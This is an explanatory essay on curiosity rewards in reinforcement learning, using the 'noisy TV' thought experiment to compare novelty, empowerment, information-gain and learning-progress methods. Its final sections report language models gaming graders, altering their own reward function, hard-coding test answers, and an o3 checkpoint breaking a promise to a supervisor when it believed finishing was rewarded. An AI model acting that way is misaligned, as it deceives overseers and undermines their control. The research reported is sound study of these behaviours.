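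Static is a much harder case than body sensors, and in the experiments random network distillation mostly failed to escape it. Bhaskara and Wang ran the method with two inputs in a grid where half the cells show static and half show fixed pictures. When the networks received the 200 pixels on display, the agent spent 22.3% of its early steps among the fixed pictures and 1.3% of its last 5,000 steps there. When they received the agent's row and column instead, it ended with 52.8% of its time among the fixed pictures. A static cell has the same row and column on every visit, so it stops being new. Neither agent knew what caused the static, so the difference came entirely from the input.

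Bhaskara and Wang also tested an agent with a 1/√N bonus, where N is the number of times it had visited a cell. Even this agent spent almost half its time in the static, because a place can be new whether or not there is anything to learn there. It spent 58.7% of its late steps among the fixed pictures, but its average error on them ended at 5.59, against 2.35 for an agent that moved at random. Bhaskara and Wang blame the time it spent in the static, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the random agent spent even more of its late steps there and still learned more.

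Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, found a similar weakness in their grid worlds, where random network distillation explored well only without added noise. In *Super Mario Bros.*, they also replaced the random photographs with random pixels, which are closer to real static. Every method they compared except their own failed badly. They suggest that random network distillation breaks down when the trap contains many new states.

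Hou and colleagues' MountainCar test fits that suggestion. Its random observations consisted of only a position and a speed, and noise reduced the method's coverage from 45.5% of the bins to 28.0%, a substantial loss but not a collapse. The two experiments differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The problem also remains when newness is measured by similarity. Hou and colleagues tested a method that rewards the distance between the current observation and the closest one in memory. On the handwritten digits, it kept giving more reward to the random transitions than to the predictable ones. Two random digits are rarely identical, so the distance is nearly always above zero.

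### Control

Empowerment is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry into its later observations. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the one-step version as

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where s is the present state, A is the agent's action and S′ is the state that follows. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could distribute its choices among its actions. The information I is a difference between two entropies:

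I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

The first is large when many different outcomes are possible, and the second is small when the action determines which one occurs. An agent therefore needs outcomes that are varied and predictable from its actions. The table gives both quantities, in bits, for the eight-pixel television, where S′ is the next frame.

| What the agent has | Uncertainty before it chooses an action | Uncertainty after it chooses | Empowerment |
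|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the kind of cause | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| A perfect advance reading | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A transmitter that gets 1 pixel in 10 wrong | 8 | 3.75 | 4.25 |
| A perfect transmitter | 8 | 0 | 8 |

A button that switches between static and a black screen gives the agent just under 1 bit of control, because the agent can choose whether there is static but not how the dots appear.

Rewarding an agent only for empowerment reverses the order of events in the thought experiment. The agent would not find static fascinating at first, because watching it gives no control. Being told that radio waves cause the static would make no difference unless the agent had, or could get, a way to produce them. Once it could set the pixels, its reward would rise to as much as 8 bits a frame. Repetition would not reduce that reward, because the thousandth frame is as easy to choose as the first.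 The agent would leave only for something that offered more control, such as a 100-pixel screen with its own transmitter.

*Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* points out that empowerment depends on the state, the workings of the environment and the available actions, but not on the policy. An agent beside a working transmitter therefore has 8 bits of empowerment before it knows what the transmitter does. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) calls this maximum potential empowerment. Effective empowerment is the information that the agent's actual policy carries into the future. It is zero if the agent never touches the transmitter or sends the same chequerboard every time, and 2 bits if the agent picks at random among four pictures.

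Learning how the transmitter works doesn't change how much control the agent could have over the dots, but it lets the agent use that control. If the agent estimates empowerment with its own world model, this learning also raises its reward, because the estimate can't include control over the dots until the model links them to the transmitter.

### Does finding a cause mean gaining control?

The psychologist Alison Gopnik has argued that empowerment and causal learning are closely linked. In *Empowerment Gain as Causal Learning, Causal Learning as Empowerment Gain* (2024), she presented the idea as a bridge between theories of how people infer causes and theories of learning from reward. Yiu, Allen and colleagues, including Gopnik, develop the argument in *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025). They start from the interventionist account of causation, on which X causes Y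 if changing X from outside would change Y. An agent that seeks empowerment looks for actions it can vary to produce matching changes in the outcome, so it will tend to discover causes. They also hold that an agent with an accurate causal model necessarily gains empowerment.

"Necessarily" is too strong for the television. An agent without a transmitter can understand perfectly how radio waves make static and still be unable to change a single dot. Yiu and colleagues write that the moon causes the tides in the sense that moving the moon would change the tides, even if nobody can move it. An agent with only an antenna likewise can't change the radio noise that causes the static. But an agent that knows the cause also knows what it would need to build to change the static, and Yiu and colleagues count building things as a second way to gain empowerment. Their example is a car's accelerator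 pedal, which creates a causal relation that did not exist before.

Yiu and colleagues tested whether people look for control with variety by showing 80 children aged five to ten and 120 adults three imaginary machines that turned one star into another. One machine always made stars of the same size. In another, the size of the slot determined the size of the star. The third made stars of random sizes, whichever slot the star went into. When asked to make an extra-small star, 46% of the children and 81% of the adults chose the correct new slot on the machine that offered both control and variety. The researchers put chance at a third.

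The participants also said which machine they would keep. For work, which meant making new things, 49% of the children and 75% of the adults chose the machine with control and variety. For play, only 31% of the children and 59% of the adults chose it, and both groups shifted towards the random machine. The children's choices for play were spread about evenly over the three machines.

A second experiment, with 66 children and 60 adults, used machines that each had one controllable feature and one random one. When the goal was to make things bigger, 73% of the children and 80% of the adults chose the machine that let them control size over the one whose sizes varied at random.

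These results show that people, including many young children, can tell control from mere variety. They are weaker evidence that people find control rewarding in itself, because anyone asked to make a particular star has a practical reason to pick a machine they can control. The question about play is a closer test of curiosity, and people chose the random machine, the one most like static, more often when asked that question.

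Older studies of infants, which Yiu and colleagues review, separate control from usefulness better. In one kind of experiment, a ribbon joined a baby's foot to a mobile over the crib, so kicking moved the mobile. Babies as young as three months varied their kicks and watched what happened. In related experiments, babies could set off a mobile or a pattern of lights by turning their heads. They smiled and cooed when their own movements reliably produced the effect, but not when it happened regardless of what they did. They also kept turning their heads after they had mostly stopped looking at the display, except for a quick glance to check that it still worked.

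## Does an agent rewarded for learning lose interest?

An agent rewarded for learning does lose interest in static, usually before it finds out the cause. Watching teaches it how often each dot is white, and after a few seconds it has little more to learn that way. A hint that radio waves cause the static can then revive its interest by giving it something to test. Its interest falls again once the tests have answered the question.

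### What one pixel can teach

*Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), which compares several intrinsic rewards, defines information gain as the relative entropy between the agent's beliefs after the observation and its beliefs before. If the agent gave a theory θ the probability p(θ) beforehand and gives it p′(θ) afterwards, then

information gain = Σ p′(θ) log₂ [p′(θ) / p(θ)].

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, but here it compares the agent's new beliefs with its old ones, not its predictions with the truth. The agent can therefore calculate it without knowing the truth.

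Take a single pixel that is white with the same probability on every frame, whatever happened before. Call this probability the pixel's bias. The agent doesn't know the bias and starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Then it sees white. A bias near 1 now seems about twice as likely as before and a bias near 0 almost impossible. In general, the agent multiplies its belief in each value θ by 2θ, so the information gain is

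∫₀¹ 2θ log₂(2θ) dθ = 1 − 1/(2 ln 2) ≈ 0.28 bits.

The agent would have learned just as much from a black first frame. The surprise is 1 bit either way, and a little over a quarter of that is information about the pixel. The rest is chance.

After n frames, the agent expects to learn about 0.72/n bits from the next one. For a pixel that has been white half the time, the exact figure is 0.06 bits after 10 frames and 0.007 after 100, while the surprise per frame stays near 1 bit. After 1,000 frames, which take 33 seconds, the surprise totals about 1,000 bits, but the agent's beliefs about the bias have moved by only about 4 bits. It now knows the bias to within about three percentage points, though it may know nothing about what causes the static.

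The expected gain never quite reaches zero, so an agent could keep refining its estimate forever if it had nothing else to learn. But it would switch to almost anything else it didn't yet understand.

The agent loses interest this quickly because it considers only theories in which each frame is independent of the last. If it also considered theories in which the pixel follows a complicated pattern over time, it would have to watch longer to rule them out.

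### White noise and the dark room

Schmidhuber's compression progress measures learning by how much storage it saves. The agent keeps a record of everything it has observed, in as few bits as its current predictor allows. When the predictor improves, the same record takes up less space, and the reward is the saving:

reward = length of the record with the old predictor − length with the new one.

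His 2008 paper *Driven by Compression Progress* describes two situations that bore such an agent because they don't let it make progress. In a dark room, every observation is the same, so there is almost no surprise, and the record soon becomes too small to shrink much further. A screen of white noise is as surprising as possible, but the record of it doesn't shrink at all.

An agent rewarded for information gain expects about the same small reward from a predictable pixel as from a random one. Suppose it has watched one pixel stay black for 100 frames and another come up white in half of them. It expects 0.08 bits of surprise from the next frame of the black pixel and 1 bit from the random one, but it expects to gain only 0.006 bits of information from the black pixel and 0.007 bits from the random one.

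The two rewards can arrive at different times, however. An ideal Bayesian agent has all its theories in view from the start and learns only from new observations. Schmidhuber's agent has limited computing power, so it can also make progress by thinking harder about old ones. Suppose it has stored 1,000 frames from the eight-pixel television at 8 bits each, and then notices that the right half of every frame mirrors the left. The record shrinks from 8,000 bits to about 4,000, and the agent earns the difference without seeing another frame. Working out the 16-bit seed of pseudo-random static would save it nearly all 8,000 bits, apart from the space it needed to store the program. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has objected that an agent with this goal could manufacture such discoveries by encrypting data and then revealing the key.)

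Learning that radio waves cause the static brings a reward of this kind only if the agent has also recorded the waves. If it has stored only frames, the radio explanation saves no space, because the dots are as random as before. Suppose it has also stored the readings of a perfect antenna, at another 8 bits per frame, so that the whole record takes 16,000 bits. Discovering that the readings determine the dots cuts the record in half, for a reward of 8,000 bits. After that, each new frame adds 8 bits for the reading and none for the picture, and the agent can make no more progress.

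### How a clue revives interest

The same discovery takes longer for an agent that has to test its suspicion. Suppose an agent rewarded for information gain has watched one pixel for so long that it's practically certain the pixel is white half the time. It then begins to suspect that its antenna reading gives the pixel's colour exactly. If it's wrong, the reading is irrelevant and the pixel behaves like a fair coin. Let b be the probability the agent assigns to its suspicion. To test the suspicion, the agent notes the reading and checks whether the pixel matches it in the next frame.

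A match is certain if the antenna works and has a probability of one half if it doesn't, so the agent expects a match with probability (1 + b)/2. The information it expects from the test is its uncertainty about the result, minus the uncertainty that would remain if it knew which theory was true:

expected gain = h((1 + b)/2) − (1 − b),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). At 50% belief, this is h(0.75) − 0.5 = 0.811 − 0.5, or 0.31 bits. At 1% belief the test is worth only about 0.01 bits, because the agent hardly expects the antenna to work. At 99% it's worth 0.035 bits, because the agent is nearly sure of the result. The maximum is 0.32 bits, at 60% belief.

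If the antenna does work, each match doubles the odds in its favour. The table follows an agent that starts at 1% belief.

| Matches so far | Belief in the antenna | Expected surprise at the next result (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 7% | 1.00 | 0.071 |
| 7 | 56% | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 14 | 99.4% | 0.03 | 0.023 |

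The expected surprise falls throughout, while the expected information gain rises for seven frames and then falls. At 30 frames a second, the whole episode takes about half a second. A real agent would need many more frames because it would have more than two theories to choose from.

A failed test can be far more informative than the agent expected. When the agent is 99% sure of the antenna theory, it gives a mismatch a 1 in 200 chance, but a mismatch would refute the theory and move the agent's beliefs by 6.6 bits. That small chance accounts for nearly all of the 0.035 bits the agent expects to gain from the test.

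An agent that looks only one step ahead may also overlook a good clue at first. If it has a 1% belief that the antenna matters, testing the antenna is worth about as much as one more look at a pixel it has already watched for 70 frames. It would therefore study a new pixel first and turn to the antenna once that pixel became dull.

The lesson's effect on the agent's interest therefore depends on how convincing and complete the lesson about radio waves is. A rumour that raised the agent's belief from 1% to 50% would make the next test about 30 times as valuable. An announcement the agent trusted completely would give it 6.6 bits at once and leave nothing to test, so the agent would skip the period of fascination.

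But an agent that knows radio waves cause the static still doesn't know how often its antenna is wrong. That error rate is another unknown bias, and the agent again learns about 0.72/n bits per look. Once the agent has established that the antenna misreads one pixel in ten, each pixel still surprises it by 0.469 bits, but it has almost nothing left to learn.

### Knowledge-seeking agents

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (2011), the computer scientist Laurent Orseau proposed an agent whose only goal is to explore its world completely. In a 2013 interview with the research institute MIRI, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, he said that the agent worked only in deterministic worlds. In other worlds, it could mistake noise for information and "stare at a detuned TV screen forever".

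Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compare three versions. Each agent keeps a list of theories about its world and gives each theory ν a weight w_ν, which is how strongly it believes it. Its overall prediction for an observation e is the weighted average

ξ(e) = Σ w_ν ν(e),

where ν(e) is the probability that theory ν gives to e. The agents differ only in their rewards. The table shows what each earns from a blank wall and from a frame of eight-pixel static, once it is certain of the right theory for both.

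| Agent | Reward for an observation | Blank wall | Frame of static |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | −ξ(e) | −1 | −0.004 |
| Shannon | −log₂ ξ(e) | 0 | 8 |
| Kullback–Leibler | Fall in the entropy of the weights | 0 | 0 |

The Square and Shannon agents both seek observations they gave a low probability. That low probability can come from reducible uncertainty about which theory is true or from irreducible noise, and neither agent can tell which.

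In a deterministic world, every theory gives each observation a probability of 0 or 1, so a low average across theories can only mean that they disagree. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) notes that entropy-seeking agents, such as the Shannon agent, learn such worlds as well as possible in the long run. A Shannon agent with one theory for each possible 16-bit seed of pseudo-random static earns about 8 bits of reward per frame until it identifies the seed, usually within two or three frames. After that, it earns nothing.

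The Kullback–Leibler agent ignores noise in any world, because its reward depends only on its weights. On average, the entropy of those weights falls by the amount of information gained, although a single observation can make the agent less certain. In the antenna example, a first match raises the agent's belief from 1% to 2%, which slightly increases the entropy. The agent still runs the test, because it chooses actions by how much information it expects to gain.

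Aslanides, Leike and Hutter also give a formula for that expectation. It is the average, weighted by belief, of how far each theory's prediction diverges from the agent's overall prediction:

expected gain = Σ w_ν D(ν‖ξ).

An observation helps an agent choose between theories only if they predict different results. Suppose an agent can't tell whether the static comes from radio waves or from heat in the television's own circuits, and both theories predict the same random dots. No matter how long it watches, it will learn nothing about the cause. But if it unplugs the antenna, one theory predicts that the static will fade and the other that it won't. If the agent considered the two theories equally likely, this test would give it one bit of information. A Kullback–Leibler agent would therefore lose interest in watching the static but would want to unplug the antenna.

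Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter introduced this agent in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (2013) and proved that it doesn't treat noise as information. They also showed that it learns to predict the results of actions it doesn't take, so it could know what a television would show without switching it on.

*AIXIjs* (2017), a thesis with a web demonstration of these agents, shows the difference in a maze on a 10 × 10 grid. A tile next to the starting point produces random observations, drawn from so many possibilities that each one is less probable than anything else the agent expects to find. The Square and Shannon agents stop exploring and watch this tile constantly, while the Kullback–Leibler agent ignores it and explores the maze.

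In a second experiment, which had no trap, the maze contained a dispenser that gave a reward three times in four and could be recognised only by its rewards. In one version, the agents knew the layout and were uncertain only about where the dispenser was. After 200 steps, the Kullback–Leibler agent had explored 77% of the maze on average, and the Square and Shannon agents about 66%. Once the Square and Shannon agents found the dispenser, they stayed beside it, because its rewards were the only unpredictable thing left. The Kullback–Leibler agent wandered at random, because it had nothing left to learn and every action was worth the same to it. An agent that has lost interest in static might likewise stay in front of the television for a while, because it has no reason to go anywhere else.

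When the agents had separate beliefs about each tile, they learned nothing about the rest of the maze from finding the dispenser. The Kullback–Leibler agent then explored 98.8% of the maze, the Square agent 86.9% and the Shannon agent 72.7%. The Shannon agent may have explored least because its reward has no upper limit, which led it to seek events with near-zero probability. In a similar maze, Aslanides and colleagues found that after the Kullback–Leibler agent had seen more than 90% of the tiles, it was still gaining information from ones it had already visited. This is the same 0.72/n pattern as with pixels.

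An agent can also value information without valuing learning. Still and Precup's *An information-theoretic approach to curiosity-driven reinforcement learning* describes an agent rewarded for predictive information, which is how much the present state and action reveal about the next state. Static scores zero, because one frame reveals nothing about the next. If the agent's present state includes a perfect antenna reading of the coming frame, the score rises to 8 bits and stays there, because the reward depends on how predictable the world is, whether or not the agent is still learning to predict it. In one of the paper's examples, the agent moves between a state where its actions have reliable effects and one where they have random effects. It already knows how both work, but it still spends two thirds of its time in the reliable one. Such an agent would become interested in static once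 it could read the source, and would not lose interest afterward.

### Rewarding a fall in error

The Kullback–Leibler agent needs a lot of computation. In *AIXIjs*, its planning time can grow with the square of the number of theories, and a neural network that predicts pictures has no list of theories. Hou and colleagues point out that the usual substitutes, such as Bayesian neural networks, also need a lot of computation and are difficult to use with images. Tracking how the world model's error changes as it learns takes less computation.

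Schmidhuber proposed a simple version in 1991. The agent measures its error on an observation, trains on that observation once, and measures the error again. The reward is the drop in error. This ought to make static boring, since nobody can learn to predict it.

But the second measurement uses a frame the model has just trained on. Suppose each training step moves every prediction a tenth of the way towards the observed pixel. The distance between prediction and frame then shrinks by a tenth, whether the frame is a learnable picture or pure noise. The reward is always a tenth of the original error, so static stays attractive, even though the agent is only slightly memorizing a frame it will never see again. For the reward to fade, the steps have to get smaller with experience. An agent estimating a pixel's bias takes smaller steps automatically, since its hundredth frame moves the estimate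 only about 1% of the way towards the observed pixel.

Real networks behave less neatly than this, and the method did badly when Bhaskara and Wang tested it on their grid of fixed pictures and static. The agent spent 32% of its last 5,000 steps among the fixed pictures, while an agent that moved at random spent 43% there. Its final error on those pictures was 2.94, against 2.35 for random movement. Bhaskara and Wang blame noise in the signal, because a single frame gives a poor estimate of progress. The memory effect may also have contributed, since it would reward the agent for watching static even if the signal had no noise.

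### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues designed a method called Learning Progress Monitoring that avoids measuring the error twice on the same frame. The agent takes the logarithm of the world model's mean squared error. A second network, the error model, estimates what the previous version of the world model would have scored in the same situation. It learns this from a short record of recent errors. The reward is

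expected log error of the previous version − log error of the current version.

After a set number of steps, both networks train on the latest data and the cycle starts again.

On well-learned static, the old and new versions of the world model both have a squared error of 0.25 per pixel, so the reward is zero. Suppose an antenna that misreads one pixel in ten becomes available, and one round of training teaches the world model to use it as well as possible. The error falls to 0.09, and the agent earns a reward of ln(0.25/0.09) ≈ 1.02, which renews its interest in the static. After the next round, the error is still 0.09, so the reward returns to zero and the interest fades.

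The agent's interest could fade rather slowly because its reward depends on the logarithm of the error. If the antenna were perfect and each round of training halved the error, the agent would earn 0.69 every round, whether the error fell from 0.25 to 0.125 or from 0.002 to 0.001. It could keep watching an almost perfectly predictable screen to remove the last traces of error.

Hou and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, that their reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain. With an extra condition, they also prove that the reward is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof doesn't quite support their description of the reward as a monotone indicator of information gain, because a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the more informative of two observations earns the larger reward.

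In a test with handwritten digits, the rewards for predictable and random digits both reached zero after about 150 steps, compared with about 400 for an aleatoric mapping agent. The two rewards stayed close from the start, so the agent rewarded for learning never had much reason to prefer the random digits.

They then tested exploration without extrinsic reward in a three-room, three-dimensional maze with 2,176 positions. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed random pixels that changed at every step, like television static. In another, standing still replaced the agent's view with a random photograph. Learning Progress Monitoring reached 1,434 positions with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other method they tested. Without noise, an agent rewarded for observations unlike those in its memory did best, with 1,276.

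There was a similar trade-off in MountainCar. The best performer without noise was an ensemble method, which trains several world models and rewards the agent where their predictions differ.

| Method | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Ensemble | 91.2% | 61.0% |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage to noise, but its lead over the ensemble is small. Hou and colleagues used only five runs, and the method's results with noise had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points. Without noise, four of the other six methods covered more.

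The experiments also included three Atari games, each with and without noise, and measured score instead of exploration. Learning Progress Monitoring came first in four of the six tests. Its score in *Space Invaders* fell by about 4% when noise was added, while the method that scored highest without noise lost its entire score.

Hou and colleagues found that the agent's intrinsic reward in *Montezuma's Revenge* declined as it ran out of new things to learn, then jumped when it entered an unfamiliar region after about 20 million steps. An agent watching static might likewise regain interest when it gets an antenna, because it would have something new to learn.

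### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang's method, Curiosity-Critic, also rewards learning, but in advance. In a blog post about it, they say they aim to give AI agents the instinct of a cat that watches an unpredictable video for a while and then walks off.

The derivation starts from an ideal reward, which is how much each training step reduces the world model's error on everything the agent has ever visited. Calculating this directly would mean retesting the model on the agent's whole history after every step. Over a complete run, though, most of the terms cancel. Suppose the error on one picture is 5 when the agent visits it, and later training reduces it to 3, then 2, then 1. The improvements are 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, the first error minus the last. The agent can therefore receive the whole reward at the time of the visit, as long as it can estimate the final error. This is exact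 only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones.

The critic supplies the estimate. It learns from the error that remains after each training step, which Schmidhuber's 1991 reward also used, but it averages that error over many visits and similar places. The estimate is therefore much less noisy than a single measurement. On the grid, the agent's error on the fixed pictures fell below 3.0 by step 13,400, while the agent with the one-step reward needed 34,400 steps.

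Bhaskara and Wang also tried a simple table as the critic, with one entry per cell. This version learned more slowly, with its error falling below 3.0 at step 25,300, but its final error was 1.91, close to the network critic's 1.86. An agent that knew the true noise level from the start spent 95% of its last 5,000 steps among the fixed pictures and reached an error of 1.74. Better knowledge of the noise helped, but made little difference to the final error. The grid is small and has no obstacles, so even an agent moving at random finds plenty to learn there, and Bhaskara and Wang haven't yet tested the method in larger environments.

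Curiosity-Critic and Learning Progress Monitoring would probably respond differently to an antenna. Suppose both agents have watched static for a long time, and their world models then begin to learn how the antenna's readings relate to the dots. Learning Progress Monitoring rewards the fall in error, so its agent becomes interested again. In Curiosity-Critic, the critic's estimate of the error is still at the old level. As the real error drops below that estimate, the reward becomes negative, and Bhaskara and Wang's program replaces negative rewards with zero. By the time the critic has lowered its estimate, the world model has learned to use the antenna. The Curiosity-Critic agent could therefore learn to predict the static without ever earning a reward for it.

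## When the reward for watching falls, does the agent's behaviour follow?

The agent's behaviour follows the reward after a delay, if training continues and another activity is more rewarding. If training has stopped, the agent may keep watching static that no longer earns it any reward.

Many agents don't calculate the reward for watching before each choice. They rely on what watching brought them in the past. In one common method, the agent keeps an estimate V of the reward from each option and corrects it slightly after every try:

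V ← V + 0.1(r − V),

where r is the reward it has just received. Suppose static has always earned 1 per visit, so V is 1. Then the agent learns to predict every frame, and r falls to 0. Each further visit takes a tenth off the estimate, which is 0.9 after one visit and 0.48 after seven. It takes 22 unrewarded visits to bring V below 0.1.

The agent will often leave sooner than that. If a puzzle in the next room is worth 0.5, the agent's estimate for static drops below that at the seventh visit, and the agent switches to the puzzle. The estimate then stays at 0.48, because only watching static can change it. That is still too high, and the agent will go back to static if the puzzle's value falls below it.

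*Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020) describes the same effect, in which a bonus for reaching somewhere new persists in the agent's value estimates. According to *Exploratory State Representation Learning* (2021), curious agents explore slowly partly because they have to "unlearn" places that are no longer novel. Shyam and colleagues named this problem over-commitment in 2019 and dealt with it by training a new policy from scratch. The 2021 paper's method trains two policies side by side and regularly resets the one that has collected less intrinsic reward, since a new policy has nothing to unlearn.

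Policy-gradient methods, which include the widely used PPO, change the probabilities of actions directly. Suppose an agent watches static with probability p and otherwise does the puzzle. On average, one choice changes the log-odds of watching, ln(p/(1 − p)), by

0.1 × p(1 − p) × (reward for static − reward for the puzzle).

If the reward is now 0 for watching static and 1 for doing the puzzle, an agent that watches static 90% of the time needs about 130 choices before it is equally likely to do either. An agent that watches 99% of the time needs about 1,080, because it hardly ever tries the puzzle. If the reward for the puzzle is also 0, continued training produces no change on average, so the habit can last indefinitely.

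### While training continues

Prasad (2026), in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tested what happens when a reward disappears. As a rough model of addiction, one grid world had a goal that gave a reward once and an opposite tile that gave a bonus on every visit. When the bonus was large enough, agents gave up the goal and stayed on the tile. Prasad then trained the worst-affected agents further, in five runs with the bonus and five without it. The agents spent 68% of their time on the tile when the bonus remained and none when it was removed.

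Avoidance habits lasted much longer. In another grid, Prasad penalised agents for having a threat in view, and they learned to avoid a lava-lined corridor that led to the larger of two rewards. After more training without the penalty, they took the corridor only 20% of the time, compared with 73% for ordinary agents. They rarely went where they could discover that the penalty was gone. When Prasad instead penalised the safe route and gradually withdrew that penalty, agents took the corridor 93% of the time.

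Like the agent on the tile, an agent watching static is present when the reward fails to arrive, so each visit weakens its habit of watching. Once it has left, it is more like the avoidant agent, because it might never find out if a new antenna gave it something to learn from static.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *What an RL agent relearns, retains and overlooks*, measured both directions in the card game *Slay the Spire 2*. Their agent, SpireZero, learns mainly from whether it wins. At first, it took the card Forgotten Ritual at three of every four opportunities. The game's developers then weakened the card so that it worked only if the player had removed another card from the fight in the same turn. As training continued, the rate at which the agent took the card halved within about 35 million decisions, or one to three hours at the speeds the researchers report, and soon reached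 zero.

Wang and colleagues then restored the original rule. They offered the card to the adapted agent 156 times, and it refused every time. When they trained it further, it left the card alone for roughly another 200 million decisions. Its interest began to return only because the game sometimes put a copy in its hand, and took 400 to 500 million decisions to recover to about half its old level. We can infer little from these speeds about a curious agent, which has a different reward. But the asymmetry is more general, because any agent that learns only from the options it tries will be slow to discover that a rejected one has improved.

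### After training has stopped

An agent whose training has ended can still learn that radio waves cause the static, by holding the fact in its working memory. New rewards won't change its policy, but its behaviour can still change because its actions depend on what it observes and remembers. How the fact affects its behaviour depends on whether training taught it to use this sort of knowledge.

*Predictive representations* (2024) describes how psychologists test this in animals. A rat learns an action that brings food. The experimenter then lets it eat its fill and watches whether it still performs the action when no food arrives. A rat pursuing the food should stop, while a rat acting from habit should carry on. Static similarly loses value to a novelty-seeking agent that learns to predict it. An agent that plans with its world model could work out that the next frame won't surprise it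 and leave at once, with no further training, whereas an agent acting from habit would stay.

SpireZero has no planning step of this kind. When Wang and colleagues ran it on the updated game without retraining, the win rate of the version that relied on Forgotten Ritual fell by 10 percentage points, and restoring the card's old rule recovered the whole loss. However, SpireZero has no language model to read new rules, so it didn't know about the change and kept playing as before, whereas the agent in the thought experiment knows what causes the static.

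A later test of the retrained agent comes closer to showing an agent that knows something but doesn't act on it. Wang and colleagues gave it hands containing Forgotten Ritual and a card that could make it work. The agent rarely wasted the ritual by playing it too early, and when the researchers played the enabling card for it, it often followed with the ritual. But it seldom played the enabling card itself. An agent in front of a television might likewise use an antenna reading it already has but never switch the antenna on.

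A designer can make it easier for a fixed policy to respond to a falling reward. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (2023) points out that agents usually can't see the statistics behind their exploration bonus, such as how often they have visited a place, and proposes adding these to what they observe. An agent that could see them might learn in training to watch new things and leave familiar ones. That rule would still work after training ended, as long as the program kept updating the statistics.

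A trained language model can sometimes act on new information about reward without further training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its training. The researchers asked it for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of data indicating that a grader, the program that scores answers, rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. This is a single example that the researchers picked out.

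### When static also pays

Static may also bring extrinsic reward, which remains after the agent understands what causes the static. Suppose each visit earns 1 for surprise and 0.3 in points, while the puzzle is still worth 0.5. Once the agent can predict every frame, V falls from 1.3 towards 0.3, dropping below the puzzle's value after 16 visits. If the extrinsic part were 0.6, V would never fall below 0.6 and the agent would never leave. An observer who saw only its behaviour couldn't tell that it had lost its curiosity.

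The bonus on Prasad's tile doesn't depend on what the agent knows, so agents that kept receiving it were still on the tile after their extra training. In a three-dimensional version, agents that saw only raw pixels spent 63% to 78% of their time on the tile, depending on the size of the bonus.

*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that when an agent has an intrinsic reward for curiosity as well as a reward for a task, an intrinsic reward that persists may draw the agent away from the best solution to the task.

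### Does the agent want the reward?

An agent may also have acquired something like a goal, in which case its response to the explanation depends on that goal. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in a 2022 essay that trained agents generally don't pursue reward. On Turner's account, reward is a signal the training program uses to strengthen whatever computations led to it. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens the robot's tendencies to notice rubbish and pick it up. If the robot later learns that the button produces the reward, it has no particular reason to seize the button, because training never strengthened any thoughts about buttons.

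Likewise, training rewarded the agent when it turned towards the television, so it strengthened whatever made the agent turn, which could have been a simple response to flicker. The program calculated the reward from surprise, but the policy need not represent surprise or reward.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that these agents need not want reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies it. If the only rewarding object in training is also the only red one, an agent that seeks red things does as well as an agent that seeks reward.

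Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't plan, and much of the criticism concerns other kinds of agent. The online question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of learning algorithms. This is clearest for systems that search for the plan with the most reward. Turner accepts that AIXI, an idealised planner, would maximise its reward. The Kullback–Leibler agent also chooses actions by calculating the reward it expects, so it has no habit to unlearn and loses interest in watching once it expects to gain no more information.

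Language models raise a different difficulty, which Turner acknowledged in a follow-up, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*. These models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about it that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary training won't produce a system that reliably prefers a higher reward signal to finishing its task. As evidence, the post cites an Anthropic experiment in which the model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. Models do often cheat, for instance by writing the expected answers to a test into their code, but Turner counts this as finding an unintended solution to the task rather than seeking the reward signal.

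Some readers of the post weren't persuaded that the difference matters. One wrote that models like o3 seem to want to "solve the task", and that "the task" is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. Another found it plausible that AIs would care about the literal reward, and compared this to drug addiction.

In the main experiment on this question, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) trained two copies of a model, each to predict a different set of invented documents. In one set, a grader rewards finishing the task while company leaders prefer honesty, and the other set swaps these preferences. In the test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it couldn't finish the task without it.

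| o3 checkpoint, before safety training | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

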